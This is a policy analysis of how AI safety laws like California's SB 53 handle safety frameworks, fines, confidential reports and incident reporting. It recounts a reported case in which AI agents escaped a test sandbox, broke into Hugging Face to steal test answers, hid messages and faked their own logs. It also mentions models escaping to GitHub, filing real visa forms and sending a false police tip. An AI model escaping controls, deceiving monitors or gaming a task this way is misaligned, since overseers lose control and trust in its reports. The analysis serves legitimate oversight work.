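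Zhu traced commitments from old versions of the frameworks to new ones. Of those that had changed materially, 75% had become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If those count as improvements, a little under half of all the material changes were for the worse. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the frameworks as a whole got weaker, because some new commitments may matter less than the existing ones.

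Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict test, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient test, the rates were similar, at 33% and 30%. Companies usually mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment, but they were more likely to omit the direction of the change when a commitment became weaker than when it became stronger. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything.

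The study's main weakness is that Zhu wrote the coding rules and no other person coded the changes independently. AI models did the first coding and the later checks. Their results agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it. This makes the 64% figure less certain, although different coders who checked a sample still found that more than half of the changes were silent on the strict test.

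SB 53 has not obviously helped. The silent share was 60% in the three revisions published before January 2026 and 67% in the five after, but eight revisions are too few to show an effect either way. Zhu argues that the act requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but readers who want to hold a company to its word need to know what changed. He proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Publishing a "redline", a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would satisfy this with almost no extra work. The EU's Code of Practice goes somewhat further than California's law. Signatories must send the AI Office each new version within five business days, with a change log that explains how and why it changed, so officials can at least compare the texts themselves.

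### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-known weakened promise is Anthropic's. In September 2023 the company published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which other developers later imitated. It committed Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

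The old pledge had never been absolute. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Many readers still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

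Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because testing could not establish whether a model had crossed them. Governments had moved slowly, so the common rules it had hoped for had not arrived. Finally, no single company could provide some of the protections that more powerful models would need. On this point it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

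The new version moves the stricter protections into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to keep its existing protections, publish a roadmap of safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them.

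The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many close observers saw the change as a broken promise, and that some had concluded that laboratories' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were more sympathetic. They worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies would use it as an excuse, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than one the company would not follow. The old rule had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly protections or a pause.

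Six weeks later, Meta went from refusing to release high-risk models to releasing them with protections. I would not take this as proof that the worry about excuses was right.

Anthropic explained the revision in more than 14,000 words, by Zhu's count. Even so, it did not mention 58 of the 86 material changes by his strict test, or 27 by his lenient one. For instance, it did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

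SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks, and it probably did not apply to the pledge. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues judged that framework, first issued in December 2025, less comprehensive than the voluntary policy of the time. A company can therefore keep its ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. The ban on misleading statements still covers both documents, since it applies to anything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but a sincere promise that the company later withdraws is not a false statement. Readers also cannot check how the compliance framework has changed. Its change log describes four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts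 them.

Anthropic's reasoning is a problem for the whole approach. If competition keeps a company from being stricter than its rivals, then a law that enforces whatever each company promises will not make any of them strict. It may even add to the disadvantage of going first, because the company with the most demanding framework has the most rules to break. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

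### Is a $1 million fine enough?

Economists usually analyse a penalty by comparing what a company gains from breaking a rule with what it can expect to pay. The expected payment is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, and the fine deters only violations that gain the company less than that. With a fine of $1 million and an even chance of paying, a company that cares only about money will break the rule whenever it gains more than $500,000.

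That is very little for a leading developer. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Suppose a company of that size would have to delay a release by a week to finish a test its framework requires. Its average weekly revenue is about $1.3 billion. Most of that would still come in from existing products, so suppose the delay costs it only 1%, or $13 million. A single maximum fine would not outweigh this even if the company were certain to pay it. If the company had an even chance of paying, the state would need to prove 26 separate violations for the expected fines to equal the cost of the delay.

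The probability p is the chance that somebody discovers the breach multiplied by the chance that the Attorney General then proves it. If each chance is 30%, p is 9% and the expected cost of the $1 million fine falls to $90,000. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove. Breaches are also hard to discover because most of what a framework governs happens inside the company.

A fine is less likely to be too small if it grows with the company. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would earn $68 billion in a year, and the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. Even a 1% chance of paying that would outweigh the $13 million gain. California's flat maximum of $1 million is also a heavier burden on smaller companies, since one with $600 million in annual revenue needs over 14 hours to earn that much.

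One reply from defenders of SB 53 is that the fines can add up. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat each skipped test, or each day of non-compliance, as a separate breach. A hundred violations could cost $100 million. But the act ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and a company could reasonably expect a judge to hesitate before counting a single lapse as a hundred violations.

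Reputation may matter more than the fine. A court finding that a company ignored its own safety rules would be hard to explain to employees, customers and legislators. Williams and Freund think that even the old voluntary pledge raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate protections. But Anthropic still withdrew the pledge, and a company that lawfully revises its safety rules attracts less attention than it would in a lawsuit.

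SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. Somebody injured by a model could therefore still sue for negligence and use the company's breach of its framework as evidence that the company knew of the danger and ignored it. Damages for a serious accident could far exceed $1 million. This liability makes a specific promise more valuable to the public and more expensive for the company.

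Contracts could put pressure on developers before anybody is hurt. Ball argues that if independent bodies certified frontier companies, an uncertified company would find few large corporate customers and struggle to get insurance. Governments could also refuse to buy from it. A customer could already sign a contract that requires a developer to follow its framework, and leave if the developer didn't, without waiting for the Attorney General to act. For a company earning billions from business customers, losing a few of them would cost more than the largest fine California can impose for a single violation.

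## What should the public see, and what only the government?

Customers can't leave a company for ignoring its safety framework unless they know that it did, and much of the evidence isn't public. In California, companies publish their safety frameworks and an account of each model they release, but they report critical safety incidents and the dangers of models they use internally to Cal OES in confidence.

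The table sorts the main documents by reader. The European rows apply to companies that have signed the Code of Practice.

| Document | Which officials receive it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency report (California) | None separately; they can read the published version | The text, minus redactions |
| Incident report (California) | Cal OES, which may pass it to other officials | Anonymised yearly figures from 2027 |
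| Summary of risk from internal deployment (California) | Cal OES staff who need to know | No duty to publish anything |
| Safety employee's report (California) | Attorney General | Anonymised yearly figures from 2027 |
| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, with redactions | A summary and a redacted copy |
| Safety framework and Model Report (EU) | AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
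| Serious incident report (EU) | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No duty under the Code to publish |

### What companies may cut from published documents

SB 53, in the text held by AGORA, lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redactions protect, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

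The company decides which redactions are necessary. No official reviews them before publication, and the act doesn't require the company to send anyone the full version, so a redaction hides a passage from the state as well as the public. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect it mattered. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies at any time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

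Illinois has a similar gap. The outside auditor will read unredacted documents, but the state's act gives officials access to the audit report only "subject to the redactions permitted" for published documents. Oddly, the act also protects any unredacted audit report in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, although it doesn't oblige a company to give them one. The act does make published documents easier to use by requiring companies to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which will help outsiders compare companies' claims.

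### What only officials receive

California's Public Records Act requires state agencies to release documents to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal deployment, and reports from safety employees. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers. The exemption covers their reports too, though SB 53 doesn't stop them from telling a newspaper what they saw.

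California's constitution requires legislators to justify a law that limits access to public records. They wrote that these reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to redact the dangerous passages, but the act exempts the whole report, including the company's name and the date, even if only one sentence is sensitive.

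Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they don't have to. CalMatters (2025) points out that even these readers may get a redacted version.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor. The act does not expressly require their publication, although the Assembly committee describes them as public summaries. The incident report need not include even a statistic about the summaries of internal deployment. New York's yearly reports start in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029, and those reports must also recommend any changes the law needs.

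Readers learn little from aggregated figures when the numbers are small. Suppose Cal OES reviews two incidents in a year, both at the same company. If it reports only the total, readers cannot tell whether one company is careless or two companies had bad luck. If it adds enough detail to make that clear, people in the industry can probably guess which company it was.

European regulators receive fuller documents than California's do, though the public may see only summaries of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the code's signatories also commit to sharing relevant information from a model's technical documentation with businesses that build products on the model.

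### Reasons to keep a report confidential

Secrecy is easiest to justify when the information is dangerous. A full account of how a model broke out of a test environment may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and a list of the virology questions that got past a company's filters would help others who wanted to ask them. The software flaw may be dangerous for only a few weeks. Once engineers have fixed it, publishing the account does little harm and could help other companies avoid the same mistake. But a method for making a virus deadlier could stay useful to an attacker for decades.

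SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A company could usually supply all of this without helping an attacker.

Companies also have a fair claim to secrecy about how they trained a model and what an unreleased model can do, because rivals could use either to plan their next product. The claim is weaker for safety results, even those that might embarrass the company, because a rival gains little from learning, for example, how often a model tried to switch off its monitoring in tests.

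A stronger argument for confidentiality is that employees may write a risk assessment less frankly, or avoid looking for bad news at all, if they expect journalists and opposing lawyers to read it. SB 53 lets companies avoid looking, since it requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use but sets no minimum for what a company must assess. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous. Confidentiality makes an honest assessment less risky for the company. But a company that wants to tell the state nothing can still avoid making one, unless it has promised one in its own framework.

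Keeping reports secret can also get officials more detail, if companies tell them more than they would tell the public. The EU's rules roughly follow this approach. California gives companies the secrecy without requiring much detail in return. Cal OES receives only a summary of the company's own assessment and a short statement about each incident.

### Reasons to publish it

A confidential report may have only a few readers, all in the same office. If they are overworked, lack technical knowledge, or hope to work for the company one day, they may miss problems, and perhaps nobody else will notice. A company can win over one office more easily than it can win over every scientist, journalist and competitor who might read a public document.

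The field is small enough to make this a practical worry. One contributor to the report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues has since joined Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor who also co-led Newsom's working group, joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, and agencies need people with this expertise. But the officials who read confidential reports will often know the people who wrote them, or may have worked with them.

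Public documents also attract expertise that governments don't have. Arnold and Llerena observe that after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, academics, online sceptics and employees of rival laboratories asked many of the most useful questions. They could do so because both companies had chosen to publish accounts of the incident. Stelling and colleagues could likewise score twelve safety frameworks, and Zhu could find hundreds of unannounced changes, without asking any agency for a document. Outsiders couldn't do similar work on California's summaries of internal deployment, because those aren't public.

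Citizens also need some of this information to judge their government. Suppose Cal OES learns that a company's internal model can break into well-defended networks. The office might warn hospitals and power companies, or it might file the summary and do nothing. Voters could not hold it responsible for doing nothing, because they would not know it had been warned. They have a similar problem with federal reviews of new models. According to The Information, the Trump administration was refusing in early November 2026 to release information on its framework for those reviews.

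Publishing information can cause problems even when the information itself is harmless. Companies may write public reports as marketing, and a frightening headline about a minor incident hurts the company that admitted it. Arnold and Llerena note that under voluntary reporting, the most open companies attract more scrutiny than the least cooperative ones. Compulsory publication would reduce that unfairness, though a company that illegally hid an incident would still avoid the bad publicity.

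### Models that the public cannot examine

Anyone with an account can test some of a released model's filters and compare the results with the transparency report, so outsiders don't have to rely on the company's word. If a company keeps a model to itself, only its staff and the testers it invites can do this.

Arnold and Llerena expect unreleased models to matter more over time. Developers will probably be the first users of their own most capable systems, and may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. As companies use these systems to speed up their own research, the gap between their knowledge and the public's could widen. Arnold and Llerena call this a problem "as much about democratic governance as it is about safety".

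Suppose a large developer in California finishes a model in January, uses it internally to write code and run experiments, and releases it in October. If the company assesses the risk and keeps to the default schedule, it sends Cal OES summaries around April and July, while the public gets its first report in October. If the company decides the model is too dangerous or too valuable to sell, it never has to publish a transparency report about it. Its safety framework must still describe how it manages the risks of internal use, so citizens can read about the procedure but not the company's findings.

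According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of SB 53 required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models, but amendments in September 2025 replaced this with confidential summaries for Cal OES. The committee still thought the summaries were important, because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

Unreleased models are the hardest case because the arguments for secrecy and for publication are both strongest there. A detailed summary could show competitors and foreign intelligence services which company has something worth stealing, but the public has few other ways to learn of the danger. Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports that cover some of its internal models, which suggests that a company can say something useful without revealing sensitive details about the model. But the reports are voluntary, so Anthropic can leave out whatever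 it prefers not to discuss.

### When one agency cannot tell another

Confidential information can still protect the public if it reaches somebody able to act. California's SB 53 makes this difficult for information about internal deployment. The act lists the reports that officials may pass on, and summaries of internal deployment are not on the list. It also requires Cal OES to limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". The act does not ban sharing outright, but a cautious official would hesitate to send a summary even to the governor. Nor does it name the Attorney General, who alone can seek its civil penalties, as a recipient.

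Illinois's law has a similar list and a similar limit on access, although its drafters appear to have assumed that the Attorney General will see the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with such information. They write that a worrying finding is "considerably less useful if locked away in a state agency in Illinois", and they want governors, legislatures and the federal government to receive such findings.

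They also favour sharing with close allies, and note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to exchange information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock also recommend secure channels between allied governments, as part of a broader argument that the state should build up its knowledge before it needs to regulate.

New York will allow more sharing than California when its law takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the state's new AI office send both incident reports and summaries of internal deployment to other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing on a report, while for New York officials considering those risks is optional. The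 New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* announced that the RAISE Act expands access to incident reports beyond California's law. Under the final text, only officials get the wider access, because the reports stay exempt from public requests even after another agency receives them.

Sharing summaries with government agencies has drawbacks besides the risk of leaks. Each summary helps the government respond, but it also adds to what the government knows about unreleased models and the public doesn't. An agency with informal power over releases could also use what it learned to pressure a company.

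### Between secrecy and full publication

The simplest compromise would be to split each incident report. Within days, Cal OES could publish the company's name, the date and the type of incident, while keeping the technical account confidential. Companies would lose some privacy about their failures, but attackers would learn little.

Delayed publication suits information that becomes less dangerous with time. A law could make incident reports public after six months unless the company showed that a flaw was still unfixed. Summaries of internal deployment could become public when the company releases the model, since by then its existence and main abilities are no longer secret. Summaries for models that a company never releases would need a fixed deadline, and a fairly short one, because a report published two years late might describe systems that nobody uses any more.

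Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports to the government, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem. This would encourage companies to be candid, but it would also leave officials unsure which company to call, so it suits minor events better than serious ones.

Legislators could read full reports behind closed doors, as members of congressional intelligence committees do with classified material. Opposition members could then notice if the executive ignored a warning. New York will send its yearly report to the leaders of both the majority and the minority, but will anonymise the information on incidents. But few legislators could judge a technical assessment without help, and a promise of secrecy would stop them from telling voters about anything alarming they had read.

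Vetted researchers could supply the missing expertise. A law could let university scientists read assessments of internal models under the security rules that apply to Illinois's auditors, and publish their conclusions after a check for dangerous details. It would matter a lot who chose the scientists, because a company or an agency could leave out its critics.

California would probably need a new statute for most of these designs, but Cal OES already has some freedom in what it includes in its yearly report. The act forbids the agency to reveal trade secrets or endanger security, but the agency could still describe what kinds of failures occurred and how it responded. Singer and colleagues list the handling of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

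## Do incident reports tell governments what they need to know?

Cal OES can act only on incidents that somebody reports to it. The first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules came within seven months of the law taking effect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements, and outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access.

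### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and confined them to a closed test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

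The earliest dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's security responders |
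| By mid-July | Hugging Face detected the break-in and shut it down | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it | The public, though not whose agent it was |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | The public, in August |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack | The public |
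| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, with the May and June warnings | The public |

OpenAI had warning signs about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the incident, and it has conceded that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into computers, though by then they were targeting OpenAI's own.

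The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody has reported any injuries.

Some officials did hear about the breach directly from OpenAI. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, says OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union.

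### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
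- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If someone stole the weights of the most dangerous model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena call this an exceptionally high bar for a basic and inexpensive duty. A government would presumably learn of 50 deaths even without a report from the developer.

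Developers must tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Stolen data and damaged computers do not trigger the 24-hour deadline unless they put somebody in imminent physical danger.

It can be hard to say when a company has discovered an incident. If the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery of a reportable event, a report would have been due by 12 July, four days before Hugging Face's announcement. If discovery had counted only from when OpenAI publicly connected the attack with its own test, the deadline would have been 5 August.

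### Did the breach meet the definition?

Only the clause on deception could cover the breach, since the other three require harm of a kind that did not occur. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined each element of that clause. They thought the breach might satisfy any one element but doubted that it satisfied all of them, which the clause requires.

**Deception of the developer.** The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the company. But Arnold and Llerena suggested that the agents may simply have used every means available to finish the task. Deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intent, and in July nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

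Evidence on that point appeared in late August, when researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A false log misleads its readers whatever the agent intended. This element now looks much easier to prove than it did in July.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The act excludes an evaluation only if the company designed it to bring out deceptive behaviour against the company itself. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly and writes that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

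The exclusion is presumably meant to spare companies from reporting tests that went as planned, and this test did not go as planned. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that a test of skill at getting round security will naturally produce agents that get round OpenAI's security too.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than killing dozens of people or doing $1 billion of damage. The ability to hack without human help increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI.

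The breach arguably did increase the risk of catastrophe, since the act lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out against a real company. The answer depends largely on the baseline for measuring the increase, which the clause does not state. The risk was no higher than on the day before the breach, in the sense that the models were no more capable. But the breach showed that the risk was much higher than OpenAI appears to have believed when it judged the test environment safe.

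The three elements share a practical problem. Before a company knows whether it must report, it has to decide whether its agents deceived it and how dangerous they are, which often takes an investigation to find out. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes companies establish the facts before reporting, when reporting is meant to uncover them. In this case, the faked logs became public about three weeks after the later of the two possible deadlines.

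### The official response

At a hearing on the attack on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Companies can learn from his statement how the agency reads the act, though a court could read it differently.

A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the narrow scope to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a reasonable general principle. The theft of customers' email addresses from an AI company, for example, has no bearing on catastrophic risk from AI, and California law already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. But in the Hugging Face case, no comparable law required the company whose AI did the hacking to tell the public.

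Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, complained more broadly at the hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Compliance is hard to check because the company decides for itself whether an event fits the definition, and any report it makes is confidential. If a company reports nothing, Cal OES cannot tell whether the company had no critical incidents or had one and did not report it.

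### What came out by other routes

The most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Mission Local describes the limits OpenAI set on the inquiry. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the break-in at OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thought they had done a good job but said their report did not really address OpenAI's organisational failures.

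OpenAI had the most to lose on those subjects. The researchers had no right to be there, so they had to accept the terms or learn nothing. They could describe what the agents did but not judge whether the company had acted properly.

OpenAI's technical report filled some of the gaps. It disclosed the May and June warnings and found that training might have encouraged the behaviour. Axios reports that in some training runs, models were rewarded for completing a task even though they had reached the answer by unintended means. Other developers could use that finding to check their own training. Even if the breach had been reportable, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to include that finding, since an incident report needs little more than a date and a short description.

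Several other incidents became public in the following months:

- On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.
- Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during testing.
- In early September Reuters linked OpenAI to a case in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it.
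- In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the practice version had failed to load.

None of the cases that emerged by early September fell under SB 53, according to Mission Local. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research, government evaluators, the companies that were attacked and the AI companies themselves. These sources reveal only the incidents that somebody noticed and chose to mention. KQED observed in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and others had disclosed no similar events, though they may have had some.

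Even with a broader definition, a company that monitors its agents poorly could meet every deadline and still report an incident months late, because SB 53's deadlines run from discovery. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an example from another of Anthropic's October disclosures. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which came before detection. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic would have had no duty to report it before late September.

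### From investigation to lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could use powers that do not depend on an incident report. In August he announced a formal investigation into the breach, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. Alabama's attorney general had already served a subpoena, and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

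By mid-November Bonta had sued OpenAI. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), he argues that a lack of safeguards led to the hack.

A subpoena can cover the internal messages and decisions that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine, so the lawsuit may eventually show what OpenAI's managers knew in May. But Bonta's investigation began only after Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the breach, and a prosecutor cannot subpoena a company about an incident that no outsider has heard of. Litigation is also a slow way to learn about a technology that changes every few months.

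### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report any event that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Such events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report a model that had deceived them, but an event could be reportable without deception or loss of control.

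They also want agencies to be able to refine these categories by regulation, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine next year. For serious cases, they want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often do not know what to ask until something has gone wrong. In the Hugging Face case, they would have asked how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen anything similar before. OpenAI answered the last question in August, when it voluntarily published its technical report.

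Many researchers would also include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real harm or could have done so. The obvious example in this case is the message board, which staff saw in May and again in June. If OpenAI had been required to report it, the state might have known in early summer that agents were cooperating in ways their developer had not planned. But Cal OES might not have understood the significance, since OpenAI's own on-call staff did not stop the test.

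GovAI recommends that reporting also cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. After an incident, developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failure and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases, so a company could no longer choose which weeks outsiders may review. The EU does not require independent investigations either, although OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

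On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, though it had lobbied against the law in 2025. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

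In October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the federal government offered a much broader definition in voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the federal standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event is not primarily a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent. The guidance defines near misses separately and asks companies to notify the government of incidents.

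The choice of definition greatly affects what officials would hear about. The answers below apply each definition to events that companies have disclosed.

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's proposed wording | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board, seen in May and June | No | Probably not, since it was inside OpenAI | Yes, or at least a near miss |
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to Cal OES; arguable on the text | Yes | Yes |
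| Break-in at OpenAI's own cloud systems | Arguable, for the same reasons | No, since there was no third party | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not, since the model used a public form | Yes, if "significant" |
| False tip to police | No | No | Yes, if "significant" |

OpenAI's wording covers little beyond the breach that embarrassed the company. It would exclude the message board, which was the best early warning anyone had. The federal definition covers everything in the table, but it depends heavily on the word "significant", and the guidance leaves a severity scale for future work.

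### Overload, cost and candour

A very broad reporting duty could produce more reports than an agency can read. Developers run huge numbers of agents, and many of those agents try something they should not. If five developers each logged 200 near misses a month, Cal OES would receive 12,000 reports a year. At two hours each, reading them would take 24,000 hours, more than ten full-time analysts could manage. The next warning like the message board might go unread among thousands of reports of trivial events. Singer and colleagues say that how to sort incident information is one of the choices California has to make early.

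The number of documents depends on the format as well as the definition. If the same five developers each sent one summary of near misses a month, Cal OES would receive 60 documents a year. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for most events and rapid reports only for a few severe ones. If engineers are still trying to contain an incident, the company could send a brief notice and supply the details later. This arrangement would also be easier for companies, though a monthly summary makes it easier for them to play down an alarming event.

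Cost is a stronger objection to monitoring than to reporting. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals would push costs onto smaller developers and could build a regulatory "moat" around established ones. OpenAI warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs while young companies often could not. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also reports that OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

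Filling in a form takes little work by comparison, but a company can only report what it has noticed. Without a duty to monitor, a wider duty to report would achieve least at the companies with the poorest oversight, as the police tip suggests. OpenAI's request goes further on this point than many of the other proposals. California could limit the barrier to smaller companies by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks.

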